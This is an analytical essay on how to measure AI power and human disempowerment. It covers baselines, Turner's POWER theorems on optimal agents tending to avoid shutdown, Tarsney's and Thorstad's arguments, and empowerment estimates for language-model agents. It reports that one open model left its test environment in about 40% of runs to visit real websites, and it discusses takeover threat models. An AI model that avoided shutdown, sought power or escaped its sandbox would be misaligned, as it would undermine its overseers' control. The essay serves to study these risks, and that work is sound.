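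For a civilization, the main question is whether people could take back the control they have handed over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of humanity's influence over its long-term course and of any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone is not enough, since people may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A government that runs its tax system on AI but could return to human staff within a year is in a different position from one that has no such staff left. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that neither AI capability nor human control has an agreed scale, so nobody can subtract one from the other without first choosing common units.

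### Power that nobody uses

Suppose an AI system manages a family's money. It can block any payment, and nobody can overrule it. In a month with 200 payments, it blocks none. An evaluator who counts the payments it blocked would score its power at 0 out of 200, while one who counts the payments it could have blocked would score it at 200.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom supports counting what the system could have blocked. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody can interfere in a person's choices at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. Likewise, the family spends its own money only because the system lets it. Making the system more benevolent would leave its score at 200, but giving the family a right to overrule it on all but the 20 largest payments would lower the score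 to 20.

The words "at will" exclude some interference, such as a bank stopping payments to known fraudsters under rules its customers can challenge. Bales suggests that whether power over people is illegitimate depends partly on whether its holder could use it against their interests or without regard to them. An evaluator therefore has to examine the checks on a system as well as its abilities. Bales notes that a group of AI systems might even create such checks itself, by building institutions that limit what its members can do to people.

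Robert Sparrow applies the idea to AI in "Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master", and Bales reports Sparrow's argument that people should want to avoid domination even by systems that never use their power. Stead and Hobbs hold instead that power gained through AI causes harm only once someone exercises it. This is plausible for harms such as poverty or censorship, but Pettit's followers would answer that living at another's mercy is itself a loss. People who disagree about this will disagree about the benevolent system, however much they know about its behaviour.

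Unused power also matters in practice because an update or a new owner could change how a system behaves without changing what it can do. But a score based only on potential interference would be the same for a system that never blocks a payment and an equally capable one that blocks half of them. It is better to report both actual and potential interference, 0 and 200 for the family's system, than to average them.

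### Which baseline

To say that power has grown or shrunk, an evaluator needs a baseline. Researchers have studied this choice most closely in work on side effects, which aims to stop AI systems from making needless changes to their surroundings. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines three baselines for an agent in a Markov decision process. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent was deployed. The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing or, in another version, had never been switched on. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing. Applied to human power, these baselines correspond roughly to the power people had before the system was deployed, the power they would have had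 without it, and the power they would have if it had just stopped acting.

The three can give different answers when people lose skills through disuse. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the second experiment, which had a final sample of 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it.

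Suppose people solve 95% of such problems with the assistant and 71% after losing it, while people who never had it solve 77%. The assistant adds 24 percentage points compared with the same people after they lose it, but only 18 compared with people who never had it. The six-point difference, a quarter of the apparent benefit, comes from making up for ability that the assistant itself had reduced. An evaluator who only compares people's scores before and after they lose the assistant will therefore rate it as more useful the more skill they lose. If their unaided score fell to 40%, the measured benefit would rise to 55 points.

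Comparing people with how they were before the system also misleads, because they would have changed anyway. If a ten-year-old cannot add fractions, uses an assistant for two years and still cannot, she has lost nothing compared with her starting point, but without the assistant she would probably have learned. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), similarly notes that a machine agent judged against the starting state can incur a penalty because the hands of a clock have moved.

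The fraction experiment is limited evidence of lasting disempowerment. The session took about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect's duration is unknown. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some of the gap may reflect less effort rather than less ability. A reading experiment gave a larger gap, 76% against 89%. The first fraction experiment also gave a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its screening rule probably removed more weak solvers from the group without AI. The second experiment corrected this problem.

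When a system changes people's preferences, their situation after it is removed is an even worse baseline. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on caused a small conservative shift, of 0.12 standard deviations, in their views on policy and current events. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. An evaluator who tested only switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no influence on these views.

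A likely reason, according to Gauthier and colleagues, is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. Since only about a quarter of users had started on the time-ordered feed, the two groups may also have differed in how easily they changed their minds. The researchers found no significant effect on which party people identified with, so the experiment does not show that the algorithm reshaped their politics as a whole.

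In both experiments, the most informative baseline was life without the system, which the researchers could observe in people who had not used it during the study. This baseline is harder to observe once almost everyone uses similar systems. The evaluator must also decide whether the world without one assistant still contains its competitors. If it does, people would probably have switched to another assistant and lost the same skills, and the comparison would show almost no effect. Even in a simulation, the world without the system may not be a single state. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests agents in an environment where small changes can have large consequences, uses a range of possible outcomes as its baseline.

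An evaluator who treats inaction as a harmless baseline will also miss the power a system has because people depend on it. In Turner's stepwise version, an agent that does nothing gets a penalty of zero by definition. But if an AI system runs a hospital's ventilators, stopping is one of the most powerful things it can do. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) likewise warns that doing nothing is not always safe.

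Vanessa Kosoy has proposed comparing an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses this baseline alongside the others. This baseline works better for the ventilator example, since somebody would still be running the ventilators. The problem of lost skills remains, though, because the human who takes over may be out of practice.

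The choice of baseline also matters if a developer trains a system to score well on the measure. Suppose the developer penalizes the career adviser whenever a user's ambitions differ from what they would have been without it. After shifting the woman's ambitions from the council to a promotion, the adviser could reduce its penalty by talking her back, even if she was now happy with her choice. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the general problem that this baseline rewards an agent for reversing its past actions, even when reversing them does harm. Stepwise inaction removes this incentive, but only by accepting what the woman wants now as the new starting point.

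Choosing a baseline also doesn't settle how much power people ought to have. An AI system that replaces a dictator who makes every decision may leave his subjects with no less power than before, but that would not make the new arrangement acceptable.

A report that gives a figure for power should state:

1. whose power it is: the AI system's, its operators', its users' or other people's
2. which goals or decisions it covers, at what scale and over what period
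3. whether it counts unused power, and who could stop its holder from using it
4. whether people have the AI system's help when the evaluator measures their abilities
5. whose wants it relies on, if any, and when the evaluator recorded them
6. the baseline, including which other AI systems remain available in it

For the career adviser, an evaluator might report the woman's chance of winning a council seat within two years if she tried without the adviser's help. The evaluator would choose that goal because the woman held it before her first conversation with the adviser, and would compare her chance with that of similar women who had never used any AI adviser.

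## Measuring how well an agent could do across many goals

The most widely used formal measure of power as ability is POWER, which averages how well an agent could do across many reward functions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to clarify a dispute about whether highly intelligent machines would seek power. Some people feared they would, while others thought this fear came from imagining machines with human instincts.

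### The formula

POWER is a property of the state an agent is in, such as the warehouse robot's position at the loading dock. The formula is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E(V(s, γ, R) − R(s))

Here s is the state, γ is the discount factor and R is a reward function. V(s, γ, R) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from s if R were the agent's goal. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution that the researcher chooses. R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, and Turner and colleagues subtract it because the agent has no control over where it starts. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ rescales the result to the size of a single reward. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every future step adds up to 9 after discounting and the fraction is 1/9, so an agent that could get those rewards under every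 reward function would score 1.

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of n final outcomes and must then stay there forever. The reward for each outcome is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best policy is to go to the outcome with the highest reward, so POWER is the average value of the highest of the n rewards. The chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the highest is n/(n + 1) on average. POWER is therefore 0.50 with one outcome, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four, whatever the discount factor.

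From the dock, the warehouse robot can choose any of its three states and remain there, so its POWER is 0.75. Once it is off, it has only one possible future, so its POWER is 0.50. In the storeroom, its POWER is about 0.74 if γ is 0.9, slightly less than at the dock because the robot must drive back to the dock before it can switch off. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER, so driving to the storeroom seeks more POWER than switching off but less than staying at the dock.

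### What the theorems prove

These scores depend on the assumption that every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and nobody knows how the goals of future AI systems will be distributed. Turner and colleagues therefore proved results that hold for any distribution, though in a weaker sense. They list a reward function's permutations, which are all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. In their sense, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, on every such list, at least as many permutations support it as contradict it.

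Suppose the robot's three rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to assign them to the three states. If the robot is at the dock, switching off is best in the two cases where the off state gets 0.9, and staying on is best in the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same count, even if an engineer had chosen them carefully.

The general theorems require a symmetry in the environment. For example, an agent might face a fork where each branch leads to states it cannot reach by the other. The right branch contains a copy of the left if swapping the labels of some states would make every future available on the left match one available on the right. Going right then leads to at least as much POWER as going left for most reward functions, and is optimal for at least as many of them.

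This kind of exact match is rare, but the condition is easier to meet if the agent is so patient that it cares only about its average reward in the long run. Turner and colleagues prove that such an agent tends not to settle permanently in any given state if it has others to choose from. A robot could still pass through the middle of a room without settling there, but it can't pass through shutdown, so for most reward functions it will avoid shutdown altogether. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once by running into a ghost or stay alive and reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's usual scoring.

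The action that leads to more POWER is sometimes the wrong one for most goals, so these results are not true by definition. Suppose a traveller can go to a central station with trains to three towns, or to a local stop with trains to two of the same towns. Each town is equally likely to be her favourite. The central station has a POWER of 0.75 and the local stop 0.67. But if the central station is out of her way, she should go there only if her favourite is the town that the local stop doesn't serve. The local stop is therefore the better choice for two-thirds of her possible goals. Turner and colleagues give an abstract example with the same numbers.

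Their theorems apply to optimal policies in models with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. Real AI systems are rarely optimal and often have incomplete information. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that optimality is not necessary if the agent's decision-making is retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. For example, a rule might take a number from 1 to 6 and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. This rule isn't trying to maximize anything, but it chooses B for five of its six settings. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it. How often the first rule chooses B in practice depends on who picks the number, and if engineers always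 set it to 1, the rule will always choose A.

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and training rules out many goals an AI system might otherwise have had. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider the goals that training leaves open. Under their assumptions, a researcher can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly, without changing any reward the agent received in training. If the agent is patient enough, the swap will turn it away from shutdown, because it can collect the other reward many times but the shutdown reward only once. The training record therefore fits both a goal that favours shutdown and one that favours avoiding it. Considering only goals that fit the record is much better than counting every possible permutation of rewards, but it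 doesn't establish which goal the agent would learn, since training may favour one goal over another that fits equally well.

### Ranking situations without a score

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) instead compares power without requiring a particular distribution of goals. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it allows the agent to bring about a wider range of lotteries.

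Tarsney then asks which situation an agent with a random goal would choose. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that every pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The answer depends on what "wider" means, and he proves results for four meanings.

| Ordering | Situation A gives more power than B if | An agent with a random goal is |
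|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | every lottery B offers lies strictly inside the range A offers, so A allows some improvement in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after swapping the labels of some outcomes | at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after swapping the labels of some outcomes | more likely to choose A than B |

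Survival is an example of inclusion. If an agent could get the same outcome by staying alive and doing nothing as it would by dying, then survival keeps that outcome available and usually adds others. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it and act as it would have without it.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow warns that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his proofs for inclusion and interiority are fairly elementary, but replies that they also have implications for the risks agents will take. If A is better than B in the sense of interiority, an agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a chance of getting A, whatever its goal.

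However, inclusion and interiority rarely hold in practice, since most choices close off some possibilities while keeping others open. Someone who joins the army, for example, gains some options and loses others. Tarsney proves that any ranking that covers every pair of situations will sometimes fail to predict which one an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two simple situations, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gains more from avoiding the worst outcome. If it values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, it is certain to get 1 in the first situation but gets only 5/6 on average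 in the second. An agent that is hard to please gains more from a better chance of the best outcome. If it values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it gets 1/3 on average in the first situation and 1/2 in the second.

POWER does score both situations, at exactly 0.60 each if rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An evaluator who saw only these scores might conclude that the situations were interchangeable, although almost any agent of either kind would clearly prefer one to the other. Leaving them unranked, as Tarsney does, is more informative here than calling them tied.

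Tarsney thinks his positive results matter most for agents that could gain absolute power, or close to it, where absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation could be better for any goal, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt had serious drawbacks. If future AI systems instead face many competing powers, as people do now, seeking power will usually be risky and require giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Knowing that power is useful would then be little help in predicting what these systems will do.

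### Which goals to average over

To calculate POWER, a researcher has to choose a distribution of goals, and the score depends on that choice. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the off state has the highest possible POWER. If the reward for being off is 1, the off state scores 1, even though a robot that is switched off cannot do anything. By comparison, an agent that can choose among four outcomes, each with a random reward, scores only 0.80. A critic could therefore object that POWER counts good fortune as control. Scores based on random rewards also include some good fortune, since an agent with only one possible outcome has no choice but still scores 0.50.

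One reply is that the researcher should choose a distribution that treats all states alike, so that none has an advantage before the agent acts. The theorems about "most" reward functions do something similar, because they group each reward function with permutations that give the same rewards to different states. Another solution is to subtract what the agent would get by choosing at random. An agent with one available outcome then scores 0, with two it scores 0.17, and with four it scores 0.30. The off state that every goal rewards also scores 0. This adjusted score is a better measure of control, but the original better predicts whether the agent will get what it wants, since that also depends on luck.

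The distribution also determines how much an agent gains from having more options. With uniform rewards, an agent that can choose among 100 outcomes scores 0.99, not much more than the 0.80 it would score with four. If each outcome instead has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, the agent scores about 0.04 with four outcomes and about 0.63 with 100. An evaluator who reports POWER for an AI system should therefore calculate it under at least two quite different distributions and check whether her conclusion holds under each.

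### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports the argument for catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. He also notes that POWER corresponds to none of Bales's three forms of disempowerment, and an agent could seek it for a benign purpose such as saving the whales.

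Turner and colleagues largely agree. They write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks POWER will disempower others. Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against treating the theorems as the whole argument, but not against using them to support one premise.

Another objection is that the results depend on how the model describes shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland but can move around inside it, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Suppose the warehouse robot's off state becomes a sleep mode with six states. With independent random rewards, the robot's best state is in sleep mode 75%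 of the time, up from 33% with one off state. If the theorems describe real agents, developers could solve the shutdown problem by giving AI systems a Dreamland. But real agents might see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do.

The best response is probably to accept that real agents would see this, and to count only differences that are likely to matter to their goals. Shutdown would then still be one outcome among many, because the things an AI system could do while running differ in many important ways. But the analyst would have to judge which differences are likely to matter, because the theorems do not specify them. An analyst who counted colour schemes for a hospital's website would need to make the same judgment.

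In his 2026 article, Thorstad adds that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most permutations of its values would lead it to avoid shutdown, because it acts on the values it has. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, and doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder as options raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from half to three-quarters, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. In a 2024 paper, he similarly objects that the theorems leave out designers' efforts, and that existing AI systems can already reproduce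 many human moral judgments.

This is Thorstad's strongest objection, and it shows that the proportion of permutations is not an estimate of how often real systems will seek power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's result gives a better reply, because it concerns goals that fit the training record equally well. Thorstad's upbringing taught him a great deal about how to treat old ladies, but an assistant trained only in situations where nobody tries to switch it off may learn much less about shutdown. His objection is therefore more convincing for situations that training has covered thoroughly than for new ones.

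Tarsney rightly says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But he admits that he has given no reason to think real AI systems will have anything close to random goals, and without such a reason, the theorems cannot justify 50% or any other figure.

Thorstad (2024) also argues that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh reasons against doing so. Turner and Tadepalli's work partly answers this objection, since a retargetable agent need not be a simple reward maximizer. They speculate that training an advanced agent with different rewards would give it different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replies, correctly, that this speculation goes well beyond what they have proved. Behavioural tests of language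 models provide more direct evidence about it than further theorems would.

### Resources, knowledge and the agent's own model

POWER is close to Levinstein and Rushing's goal-agnostic power, and their definition cites Turner and colleagues. They consider goal-agnostic power useful for forecasting, but an AI system will plan for its own goal, and the best plan for that goal may not involve taking control of resources that people need.

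Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI system trying to calculate as many digits of π as possible might do better to support an economy that can keep producing and improving chips and can recover from disasters than to seize the world's chip factories. Or it might send hardy microorganisms across the galaxy, engineered to do the calculation in any environment. A system without a body might also need people to trade with. Levinstein and Rushing still think a system might try to take over if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a material that people also need. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

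The choice of states raises a similar difficulty. A researcher calculates POWER from her own description of the world, which may differ from the one an AI system acts on. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) argues that writers on this subject usually assume, without saying so, that advanced AI systems will understand the world much as people do. If they don't, it is unclear whether they will seek money, political influence or other familiar kinds of power. One could reply that systems trained on human writing probably pick up many human concepts, including money and authority, though how far they do is an empirical question. Even if AI systems don't seek familiar kinds of power, the paper points out that they might discover kinds that nobody had thought to guard against.

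POWER also assumes that an agent knows how to achieve whatever is possible. There is a policy by which anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore propose a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent must choose between two branches. One leads easily to either of two outcomes. The other leads to three, but the agent can reach two of these only by finding two particular actions among an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, the difficult branch has a POWER of 0.75 and the easy one 0.67. Under the variant, the difficult branch scores only 0.50 for an agent that has not found the two actions, while the easy one still scores 0.67. The variant is more realistic and captures how an agent can gain power by learning.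 But to use it, an evaluator has to find out what the AI system knows, which is much harder than listing what is possible.

### Other people as part of the environment

A standard Markov decision process has only one agent. Any other people are, like the weather, part of the rules that determine which state follows each action. Tarsney's definition has a similar feature, which he illustrates with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that if anyone suggested another topping, the rest would agree. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

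If there are four possible pizzas, each friend has a POWER of 0.80. If one of them stops deferring and insists on choosing, her POWER stays at 0.80, but each of the others drops to 0.50 because they can no longer affect the result. An evaluator who measured only her POWER would find no change. To find out whether power is rivalrous, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss, the evaluator has to calculate POWER separately for each agent and include the others' behaviour in the model. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not give way, but leaves the formal question open.

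Even this calculation takes people's dispositions as given. The scores are the same whether the friends were always deferential or one of them spent years teaching the others to defer to her. The same problem arises with the career adviser. Suppose the model has only two outcomes, in which the woman either stands for the council or doesn't, and the adviser can already decide which by helping with her application or losing the forms. The adviser's POWER is 0.67, and it stays at 0.67 if the adviser also learns to change her mind, because shaping her preferences only adds another way to reach the same two outcomes.

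If the model also includes what the woman wants, and the adviser can bring about all four combinations of what she does and what she wants, the adviser's POWER rises to 0.80. Her own POWER stays at 0.67 because she can still choose between a campaign and a promotion, whichever of the two she wants.

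## Measuring how far actions determine what happens

POWER scores depend on which goals a researcher averages over. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure, empowerment, that does not depend on goals. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens later. An agent with high empowerment can reliably bring about many different situations.

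### Information, capacity and empowerment

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, and someone sets the switch by tossing a fair coin. Learning the switch's position removes all uncertainty about whether the lamp is on, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp flickers regardless of the switch, the mutual information is 0.

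Mutual information also depends on how people use the switch. If nobody ever touches it, the lamp never changes, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the mutual information is again 0. Engineers therefore define the capacity of a channel as the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could achieve. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to the later state of the world:

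C(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

Here s is the present state, A is the action, S′ is the later state and H is entropy. p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and the maximum is over all choices of p(a). The first entropy is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Subtracting the second removes variety that the agent doesn't control. A robot that jumped to a random place regardless of its action could end up in many states, but its empowerment would be 0. If a robot has two actions with different results, but each action produces the other's result 10% of the time, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits.

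An action can also be a sequence of steps, so empowerment depends on how far ahead the researcher looks. In one step from the dock, the warehouse robot can reach three states, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. From the storeroom it can reach two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Over two steps, its empowerment from the storeroom is also 1.58 bits, because it can now drive to the dock and switch off. Once it is off, its empowerment is 0 over any number of steps, but its POWER is still 0.50.

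Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain why the maximum in the formula matters, using an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state while the last leads to a different one. If the agent chooses uniformly at random, it reaches the unusual state 1% of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.056 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This suggests that the agent has almost no influence, although it can choose between the two outcomes at will. If it takes the last action half the time, the mutual information rises to its maximum of log 2 (about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit), which is the agent's empowerment.

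The difference grows when many courses of action end badly. In another example, the agent can always secure either of two outcomes from its starting state, but careless sequences of actions lead to a dead end. Most of the 32 possible five-step sequences end there. If the agent chooses uniformly among all 32, it has the equivalent of 1.14 distinct outcomes, while its empowerment still corresponds to 2.

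Jung and colleagues also calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi that looks three steps ahead on a five-by-five grid. Empowerment was higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners, and it rose near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gave the taxi another way to change its world. The researchers gave the taxi no reward for carrying passengers, so this rise near something useful did not depend on a goal. But empowerment would also have risen near a switch that only changed the colour of a lamp.

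If the transition probabilities are known, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best action probabilities by repeatedly shifting weight towards actions whose results differ most from the overall mix of results. But the number of action sequences soon becomes a problem. The taxi's six actions make 216 sequences over three steps and about 60 million over ten. An agent that can type any sentence into a web page has far too many to list.

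### Estimating the influence of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026; first released in 2025) estimates influence from text records instead. The records come from language models that act through tools such as a web browser. From each record, the researchers take what the agent saw at one moment, what it did next, and what it saw a random number of steps later. They then train a neural network to pick out the real later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other records. The network does this once given only what the agent saw at the first moment, and once given the action as well. If the action makes the real later observation easier to pick out, it carried information about that observation. The average difference between the network's scores with and without the action is the estimate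 of "effective empowerment".

The network works with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent similar sentences in similar ways. It can therefore learn that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, unlike a method that counts exact strings.

Song and colleagues first tested the method on text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate the true values by counting. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that both ranked the states in the same order. The method also worked well when a language model reworded the grid descriptions. The evidence is mixed for the reworded Tower of Hanoi. One comparison gives a typical error of only 0.127 bits per state, but another gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits against a true average of 0.295, which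 is hard to reconcile with such a small error.

In these games, effective empowerment rose and fell with the agents' average reward. Effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step. It rose when they gave agents a longer memory of their previous steps.

The results from more realistic tasks are weaker. Song and colleagues ran four models on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites modelled on real ones. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment and reward had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94, but the shopping site showed no clear relationship. They suggest that agents there could move around easily but failed at reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. This was better than for any of the simpler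 measures they tried, such as how varied the visited pages were, but with so few points the correlation could easily be due to chance.

The reward in these comparisons is also lower for slow successes, so it differs from the share of tasks completed. On the Reddit-like site, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of its tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini. Yet o3 had the lowest effective empowerment, at 0.39 bits, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. An evaluator who cared only whether an agent eventually succeeded, and not how quickly, would have ranked these models wrongly by using effective empowerment.

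The open model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit-like site but scored quite high on empowerment, because in about 40% of its runs it left the test environment and visited outside websites such as the real Reddit. This gave it influence over where it went but didn't help with its task. Safety evaluators may find this behavior more interesting than the task score, which would show only that the agent had failed. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, larger Qwen models scored higher on both empowerment and task success. But on the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they invented invalid commands and got back many different error messages.

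Song and colleagues also looked for single events that raised an agent's influence. They changed a site for managing an online shop so that agents had to find and enter a username and password instead of being logged in automatically. GPT-4o with a one-step memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. When it typed valid login details, its estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate can.) The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, probably because a username is no use without its password.

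This suggests that a monitor could notice when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody had listed that event in advance. It doesn't show that the agent was seeking power, because the agent needed to log in to do its job, and the study's standard instructions for WebArena include the address of a page of passwords. Empowerment could rise by the same amount whether an employee's assistant opens the accounts it was hired to manage or an intruder opens them without permission.

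### Influence an agent has but does not use

Effective empowerment measures the information carried by the choices an agent actually makes, whereas empowerment is the most information that any pattern of choices could carry. Suppose an AI system runs a hospital's ventilators and can turn them off at any moment, but never does. Its empowerment is 1 bit, but its effective empowerment is 0 because its action never varies. If it turned them off at one decision in a hundred, its effective empowerment would still be only 0.08 bits. Anyone who treats this figure as a measure of the system's ability commits what Morriss calls the exercise fallacy.

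Effective empowerment therefore mixes capability with propensity, and it also depends on the tasks an evaluator sets. A highly skilled agent that always takes the best route to the same goal will always do the same thing in the same place, so its effective empowerment will be 0. In the experiments, agents often had reason to act differently in the same place because they had been given different goals, which the estimator did not see. Song and colleagues' formula contains no goals, but the score still depends on agents having varied goals.

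One theoretical reason to expect effective empowerment to track ability is adapted from a 2024 paper by Vivek Myers and others. An agent's empowerment sets a minimum for its average reward over many goals if rewards are spread evenly over all states, the agent can reach every state, and it tends to choose actions in proportion to how well they serve its goal. However, low empowerment does not imply low ability. The ventilator system's low score sets only a low minimum, so it is compatible with any amount of ability.

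In small environments, an evaluator can calculate both effective empowerment and its theoretical maximum, and compare them. When Song and colleagues added boxes to the grid or disks to the Tower of Hanoi, effective empowerment fell as a share of the maximum, and the agents' rewards fell too. In a game, the gap probably means that the agents could not find the better moves. If the system were deployed in a hospital, the gap could also mean that it was not inclined to use its power, or that it would use it later.

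### Measuring people's power instead

Researchers have also proposed building assistants that try to increase the empowerment of the people they help. Such an assistant would try to keep as many possibilities open for its user as it could, so it would not need to guess what she wanted.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) develops an alternative measure intended to deal directly with people's ability to attain goals, allow for their mistakes, and cover whole populations. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from explicit axioms but reports no new experiment.

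The calculation begins with a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states that would count as success, such as all the states in which she is in the kitchen. The AI system, which Heitzig and Potham call the robot, is not given her actual goal and does not try to infer it.

For each goal, the robot uses a model of how people behave to estimate how likely a person would be to attain that goal if she had it. The 2025 version assumes that she acts partly from habit and partly by choosing actions that look good to her, with some mistakes. It also assumes that she has fixed expectations about what other people will do, which reflect social norms, and that she plans as if the robot might do the worst thing it has not ruled out. This last assumption gives the robot a reason to make binding commitments, for example by labelling its buttons, because she can use a button better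 if she knows what it does. Heitzig and Potham say the assumption is not meant to be realistic. The robot then calculates her chances from what it actually plans to do. The 2026 version accepts any model of how people pursue their goals, and gives less credit for goals that take longer to attain.

The robot combines these chances into a score for her power:

W = log₂(V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + … )

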